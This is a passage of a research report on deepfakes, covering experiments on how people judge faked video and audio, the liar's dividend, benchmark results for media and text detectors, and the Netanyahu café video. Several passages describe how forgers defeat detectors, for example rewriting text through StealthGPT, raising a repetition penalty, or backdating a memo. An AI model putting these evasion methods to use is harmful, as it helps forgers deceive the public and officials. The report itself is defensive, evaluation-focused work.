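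Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used much larger groups, with 1,250 British participants in each of two experiments. Participants read a briefing about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A warning lowered viewers' ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those of people who had seen no video. In the second experiment, a narrator also told some participants that the witness had convictions for fraud. Together, the warning and the information about the convictions removed only about half of the video's effect.

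The warning said that the content was "likely to be false", which leaves some chance that it is true, so giving the accusation a little weight was not plainly irrational. Spearing and colleagues instead suggest that people dislike an unexplained event, so they keep the explanation they have when a warning discredits it without identifying another culprit. If that is right, a ministry should do better by publishing the original footage, as investigators could with the Jaishankar clip, than by only calling the video fake. The researchers did not test this prediction.

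Unexpectedly, British participants found the witness more believable when the software gave her an Indian accent instead of a British one, perhaps because they were better at hearing flaws in speech like their own. A forger may therefore fool foreign listeners most easily, and they were the likely audience for the English-language fake of Senegal's president-elect.

Forgetting does not seem to be why labels fall short. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people real and fake videos of Biden, labelled as such. Participants later classified 93.8 percent of the fakes correctly but only 84.2 percent of the real videos, so most of their mistakes were judging real videos to be fake.

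Even when people stop believing a video, their opinion of its target may not recover at once. PsyPost describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which fact-checks made viewers less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Viewers' negative feelings had largely faded by the end of the week anyway, so the damage matters more to a politician who faces an election within days than to one in mid-term.

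### The liar's dividend

Clark and Lewandowsky also falsely warned people that the genuine bribery recording was a deepfake, and the share who found Carter guilty because of it fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A politician caught on camera might hope for a similar effect from calling the footage fake.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar’s Dividend*, ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about, or in two experiments watched, one of four real incidents in which a former politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then saw no response, while others saw an invented statement in which the politician falsely dismissed the report. One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true nowadays, and the other blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

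Across four experiments, both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician when the reports were written. The appeal to uncertainty raised it by 0.17 standard deviations and the attack on opponents by 0.21, which political psychologists would call small to medium effects. In the first experiment, 44 percent of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who saw a false denial. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

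The false claims failed against video in three of four tests. The obvious explanation is that viewers had just seen and heard the politician say the words, while readers had to trust an account of them. The two groups also saw different denials, which Schiff and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the gap. Readers saw the politician call the story false and misleading, while viewers saw the politician call the video a deepfake, a more specific charge because someone would have had to make one.

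The exception was the attack on opponents in November 2022, which raised support by 0.14 standard deviations even against video. By then only 8 percent of respondents had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in early 2021, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable. The experiment also took place just after a national election, when partisan feeling was high. Most people in 2022 had never seen a convincing AI-generated video, and video may well give less protection now than it did then.

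It is less clear how much of the liar's dividend depends on fakes. One of the experiments compared claiming that a story was misinformation with apologising and with simply denying it. Claiming misinformation worked better than apologising, but Schiff and colleagues say only that it was "at least as effective" as a simple denial. If a simple denial works about as well, much of the benefit comes from denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes existed.

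How the claims work is also uncertain. The last experiment used a clearer question than the earlier ones. In it, 44 percent of people who saw no response believed that the politician had really made the remark, compared with 35 or 36 percent of those who saw a false denial. The earlier experiments found no consistent effect on belief, though support for the politician rose in most of them. Some participants may have still believed the report but liked that the politician fought back. The false claims did not reduce trust in the media, which was already low.

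People have dismissed genuine official footage as fake. In January 2021 Donald Trump posted a video conceding that a new administration would take office, and some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake. There was no reasonable doubt that the video was authentic, since he had published it himself, but those supporters had a motive to doubt it because they disliked what he said.

The consequences were more serious in Gabon. President Ali Bongo had largely disappeared from public view after a stroke, and his government released a video in which he appeared well. Opponents alleged that it was a deepfake, and according to Schiff and colleagues the allegation helped spur an unsuccessful military coup in January 2019. Forensic analysts later found no sign that the video had been altered. Soldiers who attempt coups usually have several grievances, so nobody can say how much the alleged deepfake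 mattered.

In both cases the public rejected a leader's own video, whereas the liar's dividend in the strict sense goes to someone who escapes blame. In 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and asking people to be patient. Schiff and colleagues tested this kind of appeal to uncertainty, which needs only a few old pictures in circulation to cast doubt on all the new ones.

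### What carries over to real campaigns

Differences between groups in an experiment are more likely to hold in the outside world than the percentage of fakes that people caught. The artificial setting of Groh and colleagues' website could easily explain why people caught as many fakes as they did. It is unlikely to explain why cloned voices fooled people more often than actors' voices, because the setting was equally artificial for both groups.

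Participants generally know they are looking for fakes. *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking* (2026), for example, told participants at the start that some of the clips were AI-generated. Groh and colleagues' last experiment shows how much difference this can make. They gave 200 people the same kinds of speeches and asked only what came to mind. People voiced suspicion about 32 percent of the fake videos and 6 percent of the real ones. The figures were 13 and 9 percent for audio, and 7 and 5 percent for transcripts, so readers hardly distinguished real from fake. Even these people had to spend at least 30 seconds on each item and write about it, which is more than most social media users do.

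When the researchers first showed people an obvious deepfake, suspicion rose by about seven percentage points for the later fakes and about six for genuine speeches. People became warier but not much better at telling the two apart.

An older British experiment, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, had a similar result. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, reports that people who saw only genuine videos were almost as likely to mention something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When the researchers asked participants to pick the fake out of five videos, 21.6 percent succeeded, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

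Testing people on equal numbers of fake and genuine clips also makes their suspicions look more reliable than they would be if fakes were rare. In Groh and colleagues' second experiment, viewers caught 72 percent of fakes and wrongly suspected 14 percent of genuine clips. At those rates, viewers shown 100 of each would flag 72 fakes and 14 genuine clips, so most of their suspicions would be right. If only one clip in 100 were fake, then among 10,000 clips they would flag 72 fakes and 1,386 genuine ones, and about 95 percent of their suspicions would be wrong. People do not seem to adjust for how common fakes are. When Groh and colleagues cut the share of fakes from 80 to 20 percent without telling participants, they became slightly more inclined to call any given speech fake.

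Average accuracy over many clips may also overstate how well people detect fakes, because a forger can generate fifty versions of a minister's speech and publish only the best. Experimenters select their clips to some extent too, but they have to fill a balanced set. Groh and colleagues warn that the greater danger may be a single, highly polished video.

Finally, participants lose nothing by answering wrongly, and most earn a flat fee. An official may give away a negotiating position by mistaking a clone for a minister, or cause a diplomatic row by hanging up on the real one. Officials would presumably try harder than participants, but listening more closely has limited benefit. They could also ring back, search for the original footage or ask a question that only the real person could answer. The experiments ruled out all these checks, so they measure how well people judge a clip by eye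 and ear and probably understate what a careful ministry could find out in an hour.

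## Tests of detectors for faked video, audio and images

Detection software might catch fakes that people miss, because it can pick up traces that no viewer or listener would notice. Whether it does depends largely on how closely the fake resembles the software's training examples. High scores on older collections of fakes were therefore a misleading guide to how well detectors would work on the fakes now in circulation.

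### What detectors respond to

Most detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of genuine and fake items. The network learns which features separate the two, but developers can steer it towards a particular kind of evidence.

Many detectors rely on traces left by the generator. Image generators usually enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture, which can leave regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. The patterns are too faint to see, but they can show up when a program separates the picture into frequencies, from broad shapes to fine repeating detail.

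Other detectors compare the speaker's lip movements with the sound. A speaker has to close the lips to say "p" or "b", so a new voice laid over old footage often doesn't match the lips. An honest dub of a president's speech into another language often has the same mismatch, so these detectors can wrongly flag it as fake.

Errors of anatomy and lighting, such as irregular pupils, merged fingers or a reflection that doesn't match the room, are the easiest evidence to explain to a newsroom, but newer generators make fewer of them. To detect fakes of one person, developers can also model how that person moves while speaking. This takes hours of genuine footage, so it suits national leaders best.

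### From a video to a score

Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe the detector that their company, BitMind, uses for videos of people. It works roughly as follows:

1. The program decodes the video and samples about 16 frames.
2. A face finder crops each frame to a box somewhat larger than the face. If it finds no face, it keeps the centre of the frame.
3. Several large networks convert the cropped frames into lists of numbers. Most of them look at one frame at a time, but one tracks motion between frames and another analyses frequencies.
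4. For each short group of frames, the program combines the results into two numbers, *r* for "real" and *f* for "fake", and computes the score e^f / (e^f + e^r). If *r* is 1 and *f* is 2, the score is 0.73.
5. The program combines the groups' scores into one, giving more weight to the groups it is more certain about.

BitMind does not adjust its scores to match how often they turn out to be right, so a score of 0.73 does not mean that a video has a 73 percent chance of being fake. Miyachi and Uys found that the scores matched reasonably well on clean material but much less well on heavily recompressed files. The same caution applies to other companies' percentages, including the 99.4 percent that Hive gave the audio of the Jaishankar clip.

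Audio detectors follow similar steps. In *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026), Pagon, Shen and colleagues cut or padded each recording to four seconds, ran it through a network trained on ordinary speech, and averaged the output over time. A simple classifier then turned the average into a score.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on fakes that people had encountered, using items flagged as suspicious during 2024. Many came through TrueMedia.org, a free, non-profit checking service that opened to journalists and fact-checkers in April and to everyone in September. Users uploaded a file, pasted a link or tagged the service's bot on X. The researchers added posts that X's volunteer annotators had marked as possibly manipulated. The collection has 2,036 videos, 1,975 images and 56.5 hours of audio, from 88 websites and in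 52 languages, although nearly 79 percent of it is in English.

Seven people labelled the items. They searched for original footage and for reports by professional fact-checkers, and they looked for signs such as waxy skin or lips slightly out of step with the words. They left out anything they couldn't settle, which made the test easier than a newsroom's work. But people tended to submit items they could not judge themselves, so the collection is probably harder than a random sample of online media.

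The researchers tested three freely available detectors for each medium, along with 22 commercial models from companies that had partnered with TrueMedia.org. They also retrained the free detectors on 60 percent of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table gives AUROC.

| Medium | Free detectors, older test sets | Free detectors, Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Free detectors after retraining | Leading commercial model |
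|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.87–0.96 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.56–0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 0.99–1.00 | 0.43–0.58 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.94–0.99 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.56 | 0.90 |

(For one retrained image detector, the paper gives both 0.73 and 0.55. The table uses the lower figure, which fits better with the small average improvement that the researchers report.)

Chandra and colleagues report that detectors' scores fell from their levels on older test sets by an average of 50 percent for video, 48 percent for audio and 45 percent for images. Their own figures for video give a fall of about 41 percent. Even that leaves video detectors little better than guessing, which scores 0.5.

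Retraining helped the audio detectors most, and some retrained models came close to the commercial ones. Chandra and colleagues infer that the companies' advantage may come mainly from their training data. That is encouraging for a public body that wants its own detector, but it would have to keep collecting and labelling new fakes.

The best free video detector missed half of the fakes and flagged 31 percent of the genuine videos. The best commercial one caught 77 percent of the fakes, and 77 percent of the videos it flagged were fake, which implies that it wrongly flagged about one genuine video in five. About 99 percent of the images flagged by the leading commercial image model were fake, so an alarm from it was strong evidence that an image was fake. But it missed 29 percent of the fakes, so a clean result was only weak evidence that an image was genuine.

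No commercial model reached 90 percent accuracy, the researchers' estimate of what human analysts can do. They did not test any analysts to get that figure. The leader of the labelling team checked a tenth of the items and disagreed with between 6.6 and 9 percent of the original labels, depending on the medium. Two people who follow the same checklist can make the same mistake, so agreement of over 90 percent doesn't guarantee accuracy of over 90 percent. The labellers could also search the web for the original, while the detectors had only the file.

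The audio results probably overstate the accuracy of the commercial detectors, because the detectors' own outputs were used to label some of the recordings. When the labellers couldn't find a source for a recording, they called it fake only if it had audible signs of forgery and at least two commercial detectors flagged it. They did this because a skilled human mimic can sound just like a clone.

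### Political fakes and newer generators

*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos from a database of political deepfakes, most of them American. The best academic detector reached an AUROC of 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. Three detectors from a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, did worse on both, though they were built for older kinds of fake. Several commercial products scored about 0.95 on images.

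Videos were harder. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Lin and colleagues published.

| Detector | Fakes missed, of 141 | Genuine videos flagged, of 32 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive | 93 | 3 | 45% | 0.78 |
| AI or Not | 24 | 19 | 75% | 0.59 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 52 | 2 | 69% | 0.85 |
| Calling every video fake | 0 | 32 | 82% | 0.50 |

Labeling every video fake gives the highest accuracy because most of the videos were fake. Hive has the lowest accuracy but ranks the videos better than AI or Not does, so its threshold was badly set for this collection. A user checking one suspicious clip could not tell that the threshold was wrong. ChatGPT's score is also hard to interpret, because Lin and colleagues think the paid chatbots may benefit from searching online. Finding a fact-check of a famous fake is useful, but a chatbot that does this might do much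 worse on a clip that appeared an hour ago.

Most of those fakes date from 2024 or earlier. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) used seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026 to make 2,420 silent five-second clips of a person speaking in public, and compared them with 271 real ones. Some clips started from a written description and others from the first frame of a real video, which is closer to how someone might fake a known official. The study tested nine published detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. The best had an AUROC of 0.70. Another scored 0.50, down from 0.94 on an earlier test set. A third scored 0.14 on clips from one commercial generator, meaning that it rated the fake as more genuine than the real video in about 86% of pairs.

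An estimated 118 student volunteers recognised 52.6 percent of the fakes and 76 percent of the real videos. Shykula and colleagues understate the volunteers' performance when they call the figure for fakes "barely above chance". The volunteers called only 24 percent of the real videos fake, so if they had been guessing, they would have flagged about 24 percent of the fakes too. They did recognise only 25 percent of one generator's clips, as if nothing visible set those clips apart from real footage. Three detectors scored about 0.8 on the same clips, so they were responding to traces that people could not see.

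The paper's subtitle, *We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore*, is also too pessimistic about machines, because retraining detectors on newer examples can help a great deal. When the researchers retrained the best detector on official-statement clips from one new generator, it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, none of which it had seen, but did no better than before on the fourth. Retraining it on a second generator instead barely changed the average, and retraining it on a third lowered it, so developers can't easily tell in advance which examples will help.

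BitMind tries to improve detection by paying outsiders to compete, some by making fakes and others by building detectors. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions of the company's product on the same recent material, and the AUROC for video rose from 0.86 to 0.94. On the videos of Deepfake-Eval-2024, the April 2026 version scored 0.82, only slightly better than the best commercial model of December 2024, although BitMind had 16 more months to learn about that year's fakes. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1 percent of genuine videos, the April 2026 version caught 24 percent of the fakes. The company was testing its own product, but it released its test software and reported this low detection rate.

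The *Synthetic Audio Forensics Evaluation (SAFE) Challenge* (Trapeznikov, Cummer and colleagues, 2025) tested speech detectors from 12 teams on recordings the teams had never seen, drawn from 21 genuine sources and 13 speech generators. The best detector, from the Politecnico di Milano, caught 79 percent of the unprocessed fakes, 67 percent after compression and similar processing, and 39 percent after the organisers had added noise or echo or re-recorded the sound. In all three conditions, it correctly identified at least 92 percent of the genuine recordings as genuine. But the organisers altered only the fakes, so the results do not show how often the detector would flag a genuine recording of a minister speaking in a noisy hall as fake.

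As of late 2026, a regularly updated detector can do well on fakes from generators like those it was trained on. On video found in circulation, the better products typically reach AUROCs of around 0.8, and detectors trained only on old face swaps can be useless. It is less clear how well current commercial detectors handle a head of state faked with this year's generators. Shykula and colleagues did not test any of those detectors, and the terms of the platform they used barred them from faking official statements with the commercial generators.

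An independent government test could fill that gap. In February 2026 the British government said in *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* that it would work with Microsoft, other companies and academics to develop a framework for evaluating all types of detection tools.

### Why scores fall outside the laboratory

New generators are the main cause of the detectors' lower accuracy. In Deepfake-Eval-2024, two free detectors were on average 21 percent less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models than on other videos. Retraining the detectors on a collection that included such videos reduced the gap to about 5 percent.

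The older test sets may also have been easier than they seemed. Pagon and colleagues took general-purpose networks that had not been trained to find fakes and added only a simple classifier. On videos from 31 generators, this approach scored an AUROC of 0.885, against 0.898 for the best specialised detector. They conclude that such tests may mostly measure a general grasp of images and sound rather than forensic skill. General-purpose networks may also happen to register real traces of generation, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The classifier's scores varied widely around the average, with 0.63 on one generator and 1.00 on another.

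Compression removes some of the fine detail that detectors depend on. In BitMind's tests on images, the AUROC fell from 0.94 on originals to 0.86 after standard JPEG compression and 0.80 after shrinking. Social media platforms routinely do both, so a copy from a messaging app is worse evidence than the original file. Lin and colleagues found that further processing changed most detectors' scores very little, perhaps because social media platforms had already processed the items they tested.

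Partial edits are another problem for many video detectors, which assume that a fake clip is fake throughout and that the changes are in the face. Chandra and colleagues found accuracy 31 percent lower on videos in which only some of the faces were fake, and 17 percent lower when the alteration was outside the face, as it would be in footage edited to make a crowd look smaller. Retraining roughly halved the first gap, but the second grew to 35 percent. A detector that samples only 16 frames can also miss a brief alteration in a long speech. BitMind has a slower mode that covers the whole recording, but did not use it in its published tests.

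Short clips contain less evidence. None of these tests varied length on its own, but Chandra and colleagues had to cut their audio into four-second pieces to suit the free detectors. Even the retrained models were 35 percent less accurate on silent pieces, and about 7 percent less accurate on languages other than English. The language gap could be much wider for a language with hardly any recordings in the training data, which would leave the governments of small countries with the least reliable tools.

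### Models of one leader

A detector built around one person looks for departures from that person's habits, so it may depend less on which generator the forger used. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) describes a model of how Ukraine's president moves his face and hands while speaking, based on up to 496 measurements. Its developers tested it on ten-second clips of Zelenskyy, both real and fake, and of seven other world leaders and 28 people from an older collection. The model could not reliably identify the fakes from facial movements or gestures alone, but it did much better with both.

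In the Zelensky study, which Hany Farid co-wrote, the clips of other people mainly tested whether the model could tell Zelensky from someone else, which is easier than spotting a good imitation of him. The developers also relied on a weakness of the deepfake software of the time, which focused on faces and voices and had trouble with hands. They expected their approach to work for "at least a few years". Generators now produce the entire scene, including hands. In July 2026 Farid said that deepfakes had become good enough to evade tools he had created, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

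Lip-synced fakes were a problem from the start because the forger takes a real speech and changes only the mouth, as in the 2022 video of Putin announcing surrender. The head and hands still move as the leader moves them. *Watch Those Words* (2021) proposes linking movement to vocabulary. If a president habitually nods when saying "never", the word may appear in a lip-synced fake where the original footage has no nod. The method needs enough genuine examples of each word, and several hours of video exist for a president but perhaps not for a deputy minister.

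Such a model comes closer to testing authenticity than an ordinary detector does, because it should also flag a human impersonator. But it passes real footage of the leader that someone has cut up to deceive, as the callers who impersonated the mayor of Kyiv apparently did. It may also flag genuine video if the leader's manner has changed. A model trained on Ali Bongo's speeches from before his stroke might well have flagged the genuine video that his opponents in Gabon called a deepfake.

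### The video of Netanyahu in a café

In March 2026, during the war with Iran, rumours spread that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, was dead. Social media users claimed that he had six fingers in a recorded press briefing and that the recording was therefore AI-generated. On 15 March he posted a video of himself ordering coffee in a café near Jerusalem and holding up both hands. Grok, the chatbot built into X, called that video a deepfake too, as Chowdhury (2026) recounts in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM.

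Specialists also got different results. GetReal Security, a company co-founded by Farid, found no sign of AI in the picture or the sound. Two computer scientists at Northwestern University got mixed results when they analysed this video and another from the next day, according to Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, published by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.

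BOOM sent the café video to WITNESS, a human rights organisation, which passed it to three independent teams. The teams used several kinds of detector, including programs that analyse lip movements, face swaps, gaze and inconsistent pixels. Some tools flagged the area around the coffee cup. The experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket, and they thought the phone's portrait mode explained the smooth skin and blurred background. All three teams found no significant evidence of manipulation and judged the video very likely authentic.

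Their explanations are plausible, but experts who already think a video is real may find it easy to explain away an alarm. The evidence from outside the file is more convincing. The café posted its own pictures of the visit. Tuquero compared the room with a video that a design studio had posted in September 2025 and found the same beams and shelves. Sceptics had said that a screen on the counter showed the year 2024, but the Northwestern analysis found a date in 2026. The café's pictures are the strongest evidence because they came from someone other than the prime minister's office, while a forger could have copied the room and the date. On 17 March Netanyahu appeared in another video with the American ambassador, Mike Huckabee, who said the president had asked him to make sure the prime minister was okay.

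## Tests of detectors and style analysis for text

An analyst who has only the text of a forged letter has no lip movements or background to check and must work from its wording. Programs can now distinguish machine from human writing very well in ordinary English prose, but this shows a text's origin rather than its authenticity. Testing whether a particular person wrote the text comes closer to establishing authenticity, but the methods need plenty of genuine writing by one author, and government texts seldom have a single author.

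### How programs recognise machine writing

One method is to train a classifier, a neural network that learns from examples, as most video detectors do. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a news-writing model called Grover and tested how well classifiers could detect its articles. Trained on 5,000 of those articles, the best existing classifier reached 73 percent accuracy, while one built from Grover itself reached 92 percent. Like video detectors, text classifiers do best on the output of generators they resemble or have trained on.

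Other detectors measure how predictable each word is to a language model. Suppose a press release mentions "frank and constructive talks", and a model gives those four words probabilities of 1/4, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. If each halving of the probability counts as one unit of surprise, the words score 2, 1, 1 and 1, an average of 1.25. If the phrase were "frank and weary talks", the model might give "weary" a probability of 1/1,024 and "talks" 1/8. The scores would then be 2, 1, 10 and 3, an average of 4. Models tend to choose probable words, so a simple detector would lean towards a machine for the first phrase and a human for the second. The average is the logarithm of a measure called perplexity, which real detectors compute over whole passages.

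Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, refined the idea. They noticed that almost any small change to a model's own text makes it less probable to that model, which is not true of human text. Their program works as follows:

1. It replaces random two-word stretches, about 15 percent of the words in all, with another model's suggestions.
2. It repeats this to produce around 100 altered versions.
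3. It looks up how probable the suspected model finds the original and each altered version.
4. If the original is much more probable than the average altered version, the program calls it machine-written.

DetectGPT identified news articles written by the model GPT-NeoX with an AUROC of 0.95, up from 0.81 for the best earlier zero-shot method. But it works best when the analyst knows which model to suspect and can look up that model's probabilities, which some companies do not release.

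The detector also lacks the forger's prompt. When someone asks for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the reply contains unlikely words even though a machine chose them. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) corrected for this by dividing a text's surprise by the surprise expected if a model were writing at each point in that text, which they estimated by comparing the predictions of two closely related models. GPT-4's capybara paragraph had a surprise of 2.20, well above the human average, but its ratio was only 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3. Because the ratio was below the threshold of 0.901, the detector correctly classified the paragraph as machine-written.

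These early results did not hold up well on more varied material. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 detectors on text from 11 models, with each threshold set to wrongly flag 5 percent of human texts. Originality.ai did best, catching 85 percent of the machine texts, while Binoculars caught 80 percent and GPTZero 67 percent. ZeroGPT's false positive rate could not be brought below 16.9 percent.

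A single setting on the generator could also defeat the detectors. Anyone who runs an open model can turn on a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. The penalty cut detectors' accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote at its most predictable setting, but only 0.1 percent of those that the open model Mistral wrote with random word choice and the penalty. The penalty steers a model away from its most probable words, which Binoculars uses to identify machine-written text.

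### False alarms on official texts

In April 2023 a screenshot spread online in which GPTZero labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". ZeroGPT gave a similar result, and passages from the Bible had the same effect. In Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023), GPTZero's creator, Edward Tian, explained that the Constitution appears so often in training data that many models have learned to produce text like it. Each word is then highly predictable, so a detector that relies on predictability classifies the text as AI-written.

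Hans and colleagues found the same with Binoculars, which classified three of 11 famous texts as machine-written. The Constitution had the lowest ratio, 0.76, close to that of the capybara paragraph. They point out that this is consistent with how the detector works, since it measures how likely a language model would be to produce the text, and a model could easily recite the Constitution.

Memorised texts are few, but they include treaties and famous speeches that a newsroom might well want to check. Formulaic writing is much more common. According to Ars Technica, people also write predictably when they imitate a formal style, such as legal writing. Diplomats write very formally too, so a detector based on predictability alone could easily flag a genuine communiqué as machine-written.

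Many official statements in English also come from people who learned it as a second language. In a 2023 study that Hans and colleagues cite, commercial detectors wrongly flagged between 48 and 76 percent of essays by non-native speakers. Binoculars, by contrast, correctly classified 99.67 percent of essays from a website for English learners, with or without corrected grammar.

Developers can train classifiers to avoid such errors by finding human-written texts that fool the program and adding them to the training data. The commercial detector Pangram uses this technique. Wheeler (2026) praises Pangram's low false positive rate in an April blog post, *pangram is good*, and still cites the Constitution as an example of GPTZero's mistakes.

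### How good the best detectors are now

Companies that sell detectors advertise near-perfect results. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists claims of 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram and 99.39 percent for GPTZero. Recent tests by others come close to these figures when the task is easy.

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, in genres from news to résumés, and on matching passages from each of four models. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages as AI-written and GPTZero flagged 0.7 percent. A free detector, built years earlier to recognise GPT-2, flagged 95 percent of the human passages, so a newsroom would be better off with no detector than with that one.

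Originality.ai flagged only 0.1 percent of the human passages but missed 37 percent of those by Claude Opus 4. In Jabarian and Imas's main results, it missed less than 5 percent of that model's passages in every genre, because for those results they chose the threshold that worked best for each detector and genre on the test passages themselves. A ministry cannot choose a threshold this way for new documents, because it does not already know which ones are AI-written.

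The research group Epoch AI ran the test that comes closest to impersonation, using detector versions from June 2026. It chose 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, showed three models five real passages by each, and asked for a new piece in the same style. The models also wrote on the same topics without being asked to imitate anyone. Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai each caught at least 99 percent of these plain texts but missed 10, 11 and 18 percent of the imitations, respectively. They missed the most in scientific prose, 24 to 29 percent. Perhaps its conventions leave a writer fewer choices, in which case imitations of official prose may be about as hard to detect.

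AI rewriting is even harder to detect. In the 2026 study *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, various models rewrote the abstracts of scientific papers. Pangram labelled between a quarter and nearly half of the results fully human, depending on the field, and the share varied strongly with the model version.

General-purpose chatbots can now detect machine-written text about as well as specialised detectors. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a document and a simple prompt, with no web access or examples. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, was 55 percent accurate at identifying who wrote the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, was 94 percent accurate. In a larger test, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of fully machine-written texts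 and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Pangram, a specialised detector, caught the same share and flagged no human texts, though one of the study's co-authors works for its maker.

| Test of Pangram | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, matched passages | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3–2.7%, depending on the model |
| Epoch AI, plain requests | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
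| Epoch AI, imitations of an author | 0 of 495 (the same texts) | 30 of 297 (10%) |
| *Large Language Model Turnover*, rewritten abstracts | 1 of 5,000 | 26.5–45.2%, depending on the field |
| Desai and colleagues, fully machine-written texts | 0 of 9,687 | About 3% |

The best detectors catch at least 97 percent of English prose passages of a few hundred words that a model wrote from start to finish with no attempt at disguise, and they wrongly flag fewer than one human text in a thousand. This is far better than any detector does on video found in circulation, and far better than people do on text. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, even when a small model had produced it. Current models evidently don't write exactly as people do, and no detector could work against a model that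 did.

Results for short texts are less certain. On passages of under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5 percent of human texts in any genre. Pangram missed 22 percent of Claude Opus 4's short news items and GPTZero missed 44 percent. These two figures are unreliable because every miss rate for short news is a multiple of one ninth, so there were probably only nine items per model. A detector's result for a two-line message is also unreliable.

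The detectors differed more clearly when text was deliberately disguised. Jabarian and Imas ran the machine-written passages through StealthGPT, a service that rewrites text to look human. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones.

The label "mixed", which Pangram and GPTZero give to documents they classify as part human and part machine, also causes trouble. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested both detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" and low-confidence verdicts. A journalist who reports that a detector found "signs of AI" in a government letter may be relying on one of these weaker verdicts.

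Detectors can also give different results for the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles, half of which an earlier version of Pangram had labeled human-written and half machine-written. The two detectors differed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labeled machine-written and GPTZero labeled human-written. Nobody knows which detector was right, because the articles came from real newspapers, with no record of whether a person or a machine wrote them.

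For foreign ministries, the largest gap is in languages other than English. Desai and colleagues excluded all non-English texts from their false positive figure because they suspected that some involved machine translation. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars rarely flagged human writing in languages with little training data but missed much of the machine writing in all four languages they examined, including Bulgarian and Urdu. They attribute this to the underlying models, which wrote those languages poorly, so newer models may do better.

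A forger might also fool a chatbot used as a detector by backdating a text, such as a fake cabinet memo dated 2019. When Claude Opus 5.5 judged human texts, 9.5 percent of its explanations cited a date as evidence that the text predated language models. Where it gave that reason for texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, its accuracy on the prose fell from 80 to 35 percent. But dates seldom decide the verdict. When Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents, at most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the same prompt.

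### The same model in honest and dishonest hands

Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that style is a much better sign of machine writing than of falsehood. They imagined two people using the same language model, an honest user who publishes its suggestion only if it is correct and a dishonest user who publishes it only if it is false. A version of Grover's detector had to tell their articles apart by style.

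Schuster and colleagues built the first dataset from CNN articles that came with questions about their content. They used Grover to add an answer to the end of each article. For a question about where a suspect had been stopped, for example, Grover generated "2 blocks from the U.S. Capitol." The researchers threw out the 29 percent of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false by hand. They also deleted the sentence in the article that contained the real answer, so the detector could not compare it with the generated one.

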